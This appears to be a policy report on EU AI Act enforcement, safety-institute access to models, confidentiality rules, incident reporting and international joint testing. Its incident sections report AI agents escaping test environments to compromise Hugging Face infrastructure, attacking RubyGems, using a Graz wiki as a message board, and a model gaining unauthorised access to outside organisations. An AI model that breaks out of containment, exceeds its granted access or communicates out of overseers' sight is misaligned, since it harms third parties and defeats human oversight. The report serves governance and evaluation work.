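| ENISA | No power to fine under the AI Act | OpenAI's latest models, then Mythos 5 in September |
| European Commission | Fines from August 2026 | Briefings from Anthropic in April, an offer from OpenAI in May |
| US government | Export controls | Testing before release, with a promise of more |

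ENISA could not punish Anthropic under the AI Act, but it waited more than three months for access after the company's offer. OpenAI offered the Commission a model less than three months before the Commission could start fining the company. Lacking the power to punish a company therefore did not guarantee quick access, and it was not a condition for receiving an offer.

The claim is hardest to defend in the American case. On the day the export controls ended, Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for their research. The recipients include the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed US safety institute. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had sent the order that shut down Anthropic's best models.

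Part of the claim could still be true. Anthropic may have seen ENISA as too close to the Commission to count as a separate body. It had also worked with American agencies on testing for nearly two years before the order, and it needed its home government's approval to sell its products. It may therefore have shared with those agencies out of necessity rather than trust.

Evaluators need developers to be candid as well as to provide access to their models. Fear of punishment can lead a developer to provide a model and answer every question, but the developer may still not mention a worrying result that nobody has asked about. A body without the power to punish may hear about such results sooner because developers trust it more. The public record shows who received which model and when, but little about how frank the companies were, so these cases cannot confirm that trust produces more candour.

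### Does contact with a regulator cost an institute its access?

The UK institute published its findings on Mythos Preview, so the AI Office and other regulators could read them. Anthropic still let the institute test Fable 5's safeguards before the June release. Access can evidently continue even when some information reaches regulators. This is a limited test, however, because a published report may leave out the details that a developer most wants to keep private.

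CAISI's position looks harder, since it shares a department with the authority that sent the order. But by Anthropic's account, the government acted on a report by Amazon's researchers, not on anything CAISI had learned in its own tests. CAISI's researchers later agreed that the model's safeguards were extremely strong. Anthropic therefore had no reason to feel that its cooperation with the testers had been used against it.

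No case is publicly known in which an institute's confidential finding led directly to a fine or a withdrawal, so there has been no known test of whether other developers would keep working with an institute after that. It is reasonable to expect some loss of trust, but how much is a guess, and it would probably depend on whether the developer had known in advance what the institute would report.

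Developers that sign the Code of Practice also agree to give the AI Office any available reports from external evaluators, so they should not be surprised if an institute is in contact with the Office.

### How far apart should they be?

Even if both premises are correct, they do not show how complete the separation should be. An institute that kept ordinary results confidential but reported serious dangers would still be separate. Bitkom wants close coordination with the AI Office, which fits that arrangement better than complete separation.

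The main objection to separation is that voluntary access is weak. Farrell pointed out that the British approach depends on providers' goodwill, and recommended combining UK-style technical expertise with the EU's regulatory powers. The Mythos case shows three ways that relying on goodwill can fail. Anthropic did not give the EU access in April, its September agreement did not include the newest version, and in June a foreign government interrupted access altogether. A legal order might solve the first two problems, which were the company's choice, but not the third.

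Legal powers can also make voluntary access more likely. If the AI Office can test a model anyway, a developer gains less by turning an institute away, and may prefer that a friendly and competent institute find any problem first. This works only if the threat of compulsory testing is credible, which requires the AI Office to have enough skilled staff to carry out an evaluation. LaCasse noted that some AI Office officials had considered their agency understaffed when Mythos appeared.

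The evidence therefore supports separate powers and protected files more strongly than a ban on contact. Voluntary testing is faster when relations are good, as the six days in April showed, but the regulator can use a legal order when they are not.

### The planned Blueprint for structured access

In July, the European Commission responded to the access problem by planning a "European Blueprint for structured access". Structured access means that a developer releases a model in stages or only to approved users, as Anthropic did with Mythos. In its action plan on cybersecurity and AI, the Commission accepted that safety can justify such limits. But it complained that developers often do not explain how they choose who gets access, which can leave European authorities and infrastructure operators waiting.

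The Commission is to write the Blueprint with ENISA. According to the plan, the document should set out:

- criteria for different kinds of applicants, such as EU institutions, national authorities, infrastructure operators, security companies and researchers;
- security conditions, so that wider access does not create new dangers;
- a mechanism that speeds up access for eligible organisations and encourages developers to announce their access programmes early;
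- ways for organisations with access to share what they learn.

Standard terms and early notice would have addressed several of the difficulties of summer 2026, when the EU and Anthropic had to negotiate security safeguards for a single model and the extent of ENISA's use of it. Standard terms could shorten the next negotiation, and early notice would let an agency prepare secure systems before a model's release.

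The Blueprint will be guidance and will create no new duties for providers, so a developer could agree that ENISA meets the criteria and still decline to give it access. The Commission hopes to make the guidance useful to developers by linking it to the Code of Practice, which already mentions staged access as one way to reduce systemic risk.

The plan also calls for contingency measures in case a provider or a foreign authority restricts or withdraws access, for example if the United States repeated its June order. Separately, the Commission will explore joint purchasing with member states when they need timely access to advanced AI for general use. A purchase contract could give the EU firmer rights against a provider than an informal promise, but it would not override an export ban.

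The Commission set the last quarter of 2026 as the target for the Blueprint, but its publication was still unconfirmed in early December.

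## Passing findings and incident reports between authorities

A body that tests a model may learn something another authority needs to know. The AI Act regulates in some detail what its own enforcers may do with such information, but it has no rules specifically for safety institutes. What an institute may pass on therefore depends mainly on its agreements with developers and its country's secrecy laws.

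### Confidentiality under Article 78

Article 78 requires the Commission, market surveillance authorities, notified bodies and everyone else "involved in the application of this Regulation" to protect trade secrets and other intellectual property, including source code. They must also protect classified information, public and national security, criminal and administrative proceedings, and the effectiveness of inspections and audits.

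Authorities may ask only for data that is strictly necessary for assessing a risk or using their powers. They must store it securely and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose, so they cannot keep a general archive of model secrets for possible later use.

The Act's enforcers can still share confidential information with each other, because Article 78(4) preserves their rights and duties to exchange information and warnings. A Dutch authority that finds a fault in a hiring tool can send its evidence to the Polish authority, which must then protect the provider's secrets too. The rule is stricter for certain high-risk systems that police, border or asylum authorities use. If disclosure would endanger public and national security, an authority that received information about such a system in confidence must consult both the deployer and the authority that sent it before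 sharing it.

Article 78(5) also allows exchanges with regulators outside the EU under confidentiality arrangements, but it does not mention bodies without regulatory powers.

### Limits on use

Under Article 75a(8), the AI Office may use information it collects while supervising AI systems "only for the purpose of this Regulation". It could not, for example, give a chatbot provider's internal documents to a tax authority for a tax case.

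It is less clear whether the AI Office could give such documents to a safety institute. The limit does not prevent the Office from sharing them with an institute researcher it has appointed as an expert, because that researcher is helping to apply the Act. The case for sharing is weaker if an institute wants the documents for its own research or to brief its government. The Office could argue that warning an institute serves the Act's aim of protecting health and safety, but the wording does not settle whether that is enough.

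The Act is more permissive with national authorities, according to Osborne Clarke's consolidated text. Each year, these authorities must report to the Commission and their national competition authorities anything that may be relevant to competition law. National supervisors of certain banks should also pass relevant findings to the European Central Bank.

Article 75a covers only AI systems. The Act's section on enforcement against model providers has no equivalent sentence, so Article 78 is the main limit on what the Commission may do with information about a model.

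### Trade secrets and classified findings at an institute

An institute that tests a model under its own agreement with the developer is not applying the AI Act, so Article 78 probably does not bind it. The institute is still bound by the agreement, and if that forbids disclosure to third parties, the institute may not share its findings with the AI Office.

The Commission cannot use its powers over AI models to demand the report from the institute, because Article 91 allows requests only to the provider. It can, however, ask the provider, the company the report concerns, for its copy.

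EU trade secrets law allows some disclosures without the owner's consent, for instance to reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. An institute could not rely on this exception, because a dangerous capability is not in itself wrongdoing. It can more freely share results from the public version of a model, because it can test that version without receiving any secrets from the developer.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires those who apply the Act to protect classified information, but it does not require governments to share it. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU also lets a member state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. An institute could instead send an unclassified summary with the model and version, the kind of danger and its urgency. The AI Office could then run its own tests without learning which power station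 or weapon had prompted the concern.

If the Commission opens a case, the accused provider may be able to see an institute's report. The implementing regulation on evaluations, published in full by the Future of Life Institute, lets the provider obtain access to the file after it receives the preliminary findings. Anyone who voluntarily gave the Commission documents is deemed to accept this. Normally only the provider's outside advisers see the unredacted versions, and they may use them only in that case or in related proceedings. The provider has no right to see the correspondence and internal documents of competent authorities, but an institute without legal powers might not count as a competent authority.

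### Who receives reports of serious incidents

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

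The duty to report falls on the provider, but the recipient depends on whether the report concerns a model or a system.

| What the report concerns | First recipient | Who must be told next |
|---|---|---|
| A model with systemic risk (Article 55) | AI Office and, "as appropriate", national authorities | Not specified |
| A high-risk system under national supervision (Article 73) | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | The Commission, immediately |
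| A high-risk system under the AI Office (Article 75(1a)) | AI Office | Market surveillance authority where the provider or its representative is based |

For models, Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The Commission has published a template for these reports and said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This assurance matters because the body that receives the report can also fine the company.

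Providers of high-risk systems must generally report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, with shorter limits for deaths and for disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can send an incomplete report first to meet the deadline. It must inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could hide the cause. A national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report. These duties will matter in practice only once the high-risk rules apply, from December 2027 at the earliest.

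The rules for reporting incidents through the AI Office have a gap. Suppose an American company with a legal representative in Ireland sells a high-risk system built on its own model, and the system causes serious harm in Poland. The company reports to the AI Office, which must promptly inform the Irish authority. But Article 75(1a) does not expressly require the AI Office to inform the Polish authority.

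One event can also require two reports. If a Spanish company's high-risk product causes harm because of a fault in an American model with systemic risk, the Spanish company reports to the national authority and the American company may have to report to the AI Office. The Act does not name safety institutes as recipients of either report, so they depend on an authority being willing and legally free to share it.

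### A dangerous capability in a model on sale

Suppose a national institute tests a model that is already on sale in the EU and finds that it can break into company networks far better than its provider has stated. Nobody has yet used the model for an attack, so there is no serious incident to report. Only the Commission can enforce the rules on the model, so the finding has to reach the Commission's AI Office.

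| Route to the AI Office | Can the institute use it? | What must the recipient do? |
|---|---|---|
| Informal warning | Yes | Nothing |
| Request under Article 88(2) | No, only a market surveillance authority | Nothing specified |
| Qualified alert under Article 90 | No, only the scientific panel | Decide within two weeks whether to act |
| Complaint under Article 89 | No, only companies that build on the model | Nothing specified |
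| Public complaint | Yes, if it alleges a breach | Take it into account |

An informal warning from an institute is the quickest route, and it can be enough because the AI Office may evaluate a model with systemic risk without a formal alert or complaint. But the Office does not have to reply to the institute, and its officials may struggle to judge a warning if the supporting evidence is secret.

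A market surveillance authority can make a request under Article 88(2) only to help with its own work, so the institute would have to persuade the authority that the capability affected a product it supervised. Unlike a reasoned request about an AI system, this request does not entitle the authority to an answer within four months.

The scientific panel may use information from any source, so the institute could send its findings to a panel member. An institute researcher who sits on the panel would still need majority support and could not ignore the institute's promises to the developer.

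Any natural or legal person who suspects a breach in the AI Office's area can use the Commission's new public complaint channel, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. An institute without legal personality would need a parent agency or an individual to complain for it. The complaint must also allege a breach, and a dangerous model is not in itself a breach. The institute would need evidence that the provider had, for example, failed to assess or reduce the risk.

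National authorities have the strongest duty to act, and it concerns products. Under Article 79, a market surveillance authority must evaluate an AI system if it has sufficient reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority must order corrective action, withdrawal or recall. An institute could therefore trigger an evaluation of a security product that another company had built on the model, provided its evidence convinced the authority. Action against the product would not remove the underlying model from the market.

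No route that concerns the model itself guarantees an investigation. The institute would do best to warn the AI Office and the national authority at the same time, and to tell the provider unless secrecy is essential. The provider can usually fix the model fastest, and if the model has systemic risk, Article 55 requires the provider to reduce that risk.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) states that OpenAI disclosed the events publicly and to the AI Office.

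According to 高, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI contacted the AI Office after publishing the post, or if the Office knew earlier and Parliament, which has no right to incident reports under Article 55, did not.

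Two other incidents involving OpenAI's agents show how uneven reporting has been. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed two days later that the company had filed an incident report. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the requirement to report without undue delay.

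On 11 September, researchers published details of a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

OpenAI did not necessarily break the law by not filing an incident report. Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a provider has to report it. The legal definition refers to physical harm, infrastructure, property and fundamental rights, but not to cyberattacks as such. An intrusion that an operator quickly contains may therefore fall below the threshold, even if it reveals a great deal about the model. The Code of Practice explicitly requires its signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches.

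### Does the Act cover testing before release?

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the exemption plainly covers these incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that he told Euronews the law was not written with agents breaking out of tests in mind.

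The Act's definitions support Scannell. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, points out that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before release. A provider's duties depend on whether it places the model on the EU market. That means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, which a company does not do when its agent breaks out of a test.

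The Commission accepts part of this argument. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

The comparison explains why a regulator would want the power, but does not show that the Act grants it. Under Article 2(8), testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, and an agent inside another company's network is certainly in the real world. However, the Act treats real-world testing as something a provider plans and documents in advance, and an accidental escape does not fit that description well.

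The Commission would have a stronger argument if one of the models was already on sale in the EU, because the exemption covers only testing before release and would not protect a new test of a released model. Accounts differ on whether one was. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Euronews described the incidents as happening before the models reached the EU market, but Stan reported that one of OpenAI's two models was its flagship, Sol.

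This may be why legal opinion is divided. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but warn that future incidents may not be reportable. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that even models companies never release publicly may fall under the Act.

The Commission can ask many of its questions without settling the dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell models in the EU and must protect those with systemic risk against theft and intrusion. If a company uses the same computers and security staff for released and unreleased models, questions about its safeguards also concern its existing duties. A fine based only on the escape of an unreleased model would be much harder to defend in court.

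Some American states have begun to include AI development in their laws. Huxiu notes that Illinois's AI safety law lists development among the activities it covers, although the main disclosure duties there and in California still begin when a company deploys a model.

### What the Commission did next

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect within weeks of the break-in, and the AI Office sent its first information requests in late August. At first it was unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) noted on 9 September that the Commission had not named them.

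On 11 September, Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

The European Commission convened a special meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October to discuss losses of control over models, among other subjects. According to Bot Mutiny, the experts were concerned that leading laboratories were building more powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might go unreported. Nothing public indicates that the panel issued a qualified alert.

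Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The Anthropic case concerned a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily supplied documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent information requests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the Commission asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

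These requests are an early stage of enforcement, and no finding that either company broke the Act had been reported by mid-October.

### What a standing information agreement would need

In this case, the information came from the company. If an institute makes the next discovery, it will have to work out, while the danger is urgent, whom to tell and what it may disclose. The AI Office and a national institute could settle these questions in advance, although the Act does not require them to.

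They would first have to decide what the agreement is for. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that proposals for such systems have different and sometimes conflicting goals. A system meant for learning works best when people report small failures freely, while one meant for enforcement needs evidence that will stand up in court. An agreement between an institute and the AI Office would have to serve both purposes, so it should keep urgent warnings apart from ordinary test results. It would need to specify:

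- which findings the institute must pass on, with examples of capabilities and safeguard failures that count as urgent;
- named contacts on both sides, a deadline for urgent warnings and a secure channel for sending them;
- the minimum content of a warning, such as the model version, the test conditions, the safeguards in place and how certain the result is;
- whether the AI Office may use the findings as evidence or only as a reason to start its own inquiry;
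- who else may see them, including national authorities, the AI Board and the scientific panel, and when each recipient must delete them;
- how to handle classified material, with an unclassified summary as the normal solution;
- when the AI Office must reply and say whether it intends to act;
- what the AI Office may tell the institute in return about incidents that providers have reported.

A reply deadline would fill the largest gap in the worked example, where the institute can warn the AI Office but has no right to an answer. Information sent back to the institute, within the limits of Article 78 and, for AI systems, Article 75a, would help it test for failures that have already happened elsewhere.

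The institute would also need a matching clause in its contracts with developers. Otherwise it could be required to give the AI Office a warning that it had promised a company to withhold. The institute should not promise in this clause that shared findings will never appear in an enforcement case, because the access rules allow the Commission to use information it needs to prove a breach.

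## Cooperation with institutes outside the EU

The AI Office could also make agreements of this kind with institutes outside the EU, the two oldest of which are in London and Washington. The Commission can fine a British or American company that offers a model in the EU, but it has no power over the British or American government. What it learns from their institutes depends on what those governments are willing to share and on whether the AI Office can trust the institutes' tests.

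### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no regulatory powers. Thurnherr and colleagues compared its functions with the AI Office's in March 2025 and found that both bodies develop tests and watch for unforeseen risks from general-purpose AI. The institute concentrates on the most advanced models, while the AI Office must cover all general-purpose models.

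Developers give the institute access by agreement, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The institute has also worked with other governments, testing models with American, Japanese and Singaporean partners before release.

The UK institute has a much larger budget than its American counterpart. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's, which implies a UK budget of roughly $80 million a year.

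### The American centre under its third name

The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In late October, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described the latest name as recent. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the new name does not limit the centre to systems that surpass human ability.

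CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. No law establishes the centre, so a commerce secretary can change its tasks, as Howard Lutnick did in 2025. In June 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill that would put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

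The centre has also had an unsettled year. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

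CAISSI's work with companies is voluntary. Its 2025 tasks included agreements with AI developers and evaluators, according to SSTI, an American non-profit that follows innovation policy. One partner is Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models. In October 2026 Scale published DualChem, the first benchmark from its research agreement with CAISSI. It contains 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve both harmless and harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which were generally right about half the time. The best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

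ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Lutnick said of AI models in May 2025, "we're not going to regulate it". The centre's mandate, which followed, also included representing American interests abroad and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". It did not mention the AI Act, but most models that the Act's systemic-risk rules cover come from American companies.

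CAISI's mandate makes it an awkward partner for the AI Office. If the centre found a dangerous capability in an American model, its report could help the Commission bring a case against the company, which is close to what the centre is supposed to prevent. The mandate does not rule out work on test methods, however, and the centre has continued that work with the EU and others.

### The International Network

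The main forum for this work is the International Network, whose ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. It first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. According to the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024), the meeting covered AI-generated content, model testing and risk assessment. The AI Office and the UK had coordinated a joint statement on risk assessment, under which assessments should, among other things, be reproducible and lead to action.

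In December 2025, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) reported that the UK became its coordinator. The new name omits "safety", and the network's stated focus is now the science of measurement.

The narrower focus has made it easier for members with opposing views on regulation to stay in the same group, but it has not removed politics from the group. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US agency NIST credits its own centre with founding the Network and says the centre will continue to advocate for US interests there.

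The Network published a list of agreed practices and open questions in February 2026 and met again in Seoul in July. Around the time of that meeting, it completed its first guidance document, on automated tests of language models. Members also wrote their own papers, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems, Canada's asked how much evaluators should disclose, and France's INESIA advised evaluators with limited resources to begin by asking what decision a test will inform. The next guidance will emphasise AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision.

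### A regulator among the institutes

The AI Office takes part in the Network as both a fellow evaluator and a regulator. If it learns about a weak safeguard through the Network, it can question the developer or open an investigation. An institute that has promised confidentiality to a developer therefore has to be more careful about what it shares in a meeting with the AI Office than in one with another institute.

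Work on methods carries less of this risk, because an institute can explain how it tests without revealing what it found in a particular model. It still affects companies, because providers' own evaluations must reflect the state of the art, and guidance agreed by the Network's ten members is good evidence of it. The United States has a reason to take part even if it dislikes the Act, since the methods could affect what American companies must do in Europe. The AI Office benefits too, because an American provider would find it harder to dispute a method that its own government had helped to write.

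France is the only EU member state with its own seat in the Network alongside the EU's. Its institute, INESIA, can disagree with the AI Office about a test there as an equal. But if INESIA presented a finding about a model from the French developer Mistral, the AI Office would be present, and it is the only authority that can fine the company.

Germany, whose institute dates from 2026, is not one of the Network's ten members. It reaches the Network through the AI Office or bilateral partners.

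### What the joint tests found

The members have tested models together three times, mainly to improve their methods rather than rank the models. They presented a prototype at the founding meeting. In February 2025 they examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led that exercise, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

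The third exercise, in July 2025, was the largest and tested AI agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists the same nine participants. The United States, the Network's other member, is on neither list.

| | Leaks and fraud | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Singapore | UK |
| Models | Two as agents, two as judges | Two open-source models as agents |
| Tasks | About 1,500, with about 1,200 tools | Two public sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and Intercode |
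| Main things varied | Language, type of risk, agent and judge | Temperature, attempts, token limit, prompts and tools |

In the first part, testers checked whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist fraud. They used English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. France and Kenya supplied extra tasks, and several countries translated the material and had people check the results in their own languages.

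The agents behaved safely in about 40% of cases in English, slightly more often than in the other languages overall, though they did worse in English on some kinds of task. The best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. In an earlier exercise based on conversation, the highest scores were around 99%. The two exercises used different tasks and models, so their results are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still carry it out as an agent.

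The choice of judge model also affected the scores. Testers often use a second language model to grade the first because people cannot read thousands of transcripts. One judge model disagreed with the human graders in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. In most languages the judges were too lenient because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. Two institutes could therefore give the same agent's work different safety scores if they used different judges.

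In the second part, the UK, the AI Office and Australia ran the hacking tasks. They began with the same settings: ten attempts at each task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, and a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. Each tester then changed some of the settings to see how they affected the results.

One model became less accurate as the temperature rose, while the other hardly changed. Testing both at the same temperature could therefore put one at a disadvantage. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, although the UK institute warned that a low limit could hide the abilities of stronger models. Small changes to the prompts and tools also had little effect.

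Faults in the simulated computers used for testing were a more serious problem. The models had run into them in 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. These tasks could still be solved another way, but the faults may have made the models look less capable than they were. Scores alone would not reveal this, so someone has to read the transcripts. The AI Office did some of that work with Australia, Canada, Kenya and South Korea.

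The exercise is a limited guide to how much institutes disagree, because it covered few models and the testers agreed on their basic setup in advance. Institutes that work independently choose different tasks, prompts and judges, so their results could differ more.

### Four levels of engagement

In a brief for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, Thurnherr and colleagues set out four possible levels of interaction between the AI Office and the UK institute. The table summarizes their definition of each level and gives one function for each.

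| Level | What the two bodies do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | Their teams work together on a common problem | Joint tests of models already on the market |
| Coordination | Each adapts its work to the other's, so that results are compatible and less work is duplicated | A policy on who evaluates which systems |
| Communication | Each informs the other without expecting it to change its actions | Sharing incidents reported at home |
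| Separation | Each works alone because of sensitivity, different priorities or limited resources | Tests of national security threats before a model's release |

The level of cooperation depends more on the task than on the general state of relations. Collaboration suits problems that are urgent or too large for one body and that involve little secret information. Institutes should work separately when each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. The same activity can involve several levels. For incident reporting, the brief suggests collaborating on a common registry, coordinating to match definitions, communicating by exchanging reports, and monitoring highly sensitive cases separately.

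Its example of a highly sensitive case is a cybersecurity incident at an AI company. After the events of 2026, that advice looks too cautious. If an authority learned of an attack like the Hugging Face break-in days after its foreign counterpart did, it would have less time to warn the affected organisations. The two bodies could tell each other immediately that an intrusion had happened without sharing the technical details.

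Collaboration is the area that has advanced most since the brief appeared. By July 2025, the AI Office was running hacking tests with the UK institute. The tests used open-source models and public tasks, so they involved no developer's secrets. The July 2026 guidance is also joint work, credited to all ten Network members.

There is less evidence of cooperation at the next two levels. Thurnherr and colleagues proposed that the two bodies start coordinating through a memorandum of understanding. No such memorandum, agreement on who tests what, or regular exchange of incident reports is publicly known. The UK and the EU have worked separately on the most sensitive models, including Mythos.

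### Mutual recognition of tests

Mutual recognition means that one authority accepts another's test or approval as if it were its own. Aviation and medicines authorities have such agreements. A similar agreement for AI could let the AI Office rely on tests by an institute with early access to a new model, instead of negotiating the same access and repeating the work.

For high-risk AI systems, the AI Act already allows something close to recognising foreign approvals, which is different from recognising foreign tests. Under Article 39, the EU can conclude an agreement with another country and then authorise testing bodies there to do the work of notified bodies, if they meet equivalent requirements. A certificate from such a body would count in the EU.

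The Act has no comparable provision for general-purpose models, and the UK institute produces only measurements, not approvals that the EU could recognise. The AI Office could accept a measurement, for example that a model completed a simulated attack on a company network, but it would still have to decide for itself whether the provider had assessed and reduced the risk as the law requires.

Legally, a foreign test can inform the AI Office's decision but cannot replace it. A published result can lead the Office to request information or conduct an evaluation. The Office can also use the result as evidence, as long as the provider has a chance to challenge it.

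A foreign test usually gives the AI Office stronger evidence when the model succeeds at a dangerous task than when it fails. If a model breaks into a network, the transcript of the attack is strong evidence that it has that ability, whatever other choices the tester made. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the tester may have used a poor prompt, allowed too few attempts or overlooked a fault in the simulated computer. The AI Office would therefore need to know far more about the method before accepting that a model is safe than before investigating one that looks dangerous.

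The Network's guidance shows what that information would be. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) asks evaluators to define what they want to measure before they begin, and to document how they do it. Combined with the lessons of the joint tests, it suggests that the AI Office should ask a foreign institute about:

- the exact version of the model and the safeguards that were active;
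- the purpose of the test and the ability it was meant to measure;
- the prompts, tools, temperature, number of attempts and token limit;
- each change the testers made to bring out better performance, and its effect;
- the grading rules, and how often an automated judge agreed with people;
- the chance that the model had seen the questions in training;
- faults in the test environment, with transcripts of the failed tasks.

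The guidance distinguishes how a model produces its answers from how testers grade them. Testers should always use the same grading when comparing two results. But to find the most a model can do, they may need different prompts for each model, because they learn little about a model's ability from a prompt that works badly with it. Two institutes could follow this advice correctly and still report different scores, and the AI Office would have to know which one had put more effort into getting the model's best performance.

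The guidance also refers to the EU Code of Practice's requirements for internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A foreign test that follows the guidance would therefore partly meet the standard that the AI Office expects of providers.

It would not be enough, because the document covers only existing automated tests, mostly of what a model can do. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, full treatment of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and "uplift" studies, which measure how much a model helps a person do something. These are among the most important tests for systemic risk. Some of these gaps may soon close. The Network is now working on agents, and NIST is taking comments on draft guidance for uplift studies until 22 February 2027.

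Secrecy is a more lasting obstacle. Canada's institute argues in its paper that evaluators should be as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, but accepts that they should withhold dangerous material, such as data on biological weapons or ways around a model's safeguards. Scale likewise withholds DualChem's data, because models could otherwise learn the answers. The AI Office would thus find tests of the most dangerous abilities harder to check than tests of ordinary ones. The Act's provision for confidential exchanges with foreign regulators may not help, because neither the UK institute nor CAISSI is a regulator.

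Thurnherr and colleagues list mutual recognition of results as a form of collaboration. They also suggest that the two bodies interpret the same results separately where the methods are uncertain, since a second reading can reveal something the first one missed. The methods are still uncertain for most tests of dangerous capabilities. For now, the AI Office should use British results as evidence, repeat part of the test itself, and trust whole categories of test once its results consistently agree with the British ones.

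### The German agreements with Britain and France

In the first of two 2026 statements on cooperation between national institutes, the UK and Germany agreed to work together more closely on AI safety and security. The *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, available from the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce, names the UK institute and its parent department for the UK, and the new German institute and the digital and interior ministries for Germany. The two countries will share good practice in evaluation, including for cybersecurity, align their research priorities and exchange expertise between their teams.

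The statement is cautiously worded on EU law. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said the cooperation reflected Germany's membership of the EU and the powers that the AI Act gives to the AI Office. The German institute can learn from the British one how to test a model, but it cannot promise the UK how the EU will treat that model's provider.

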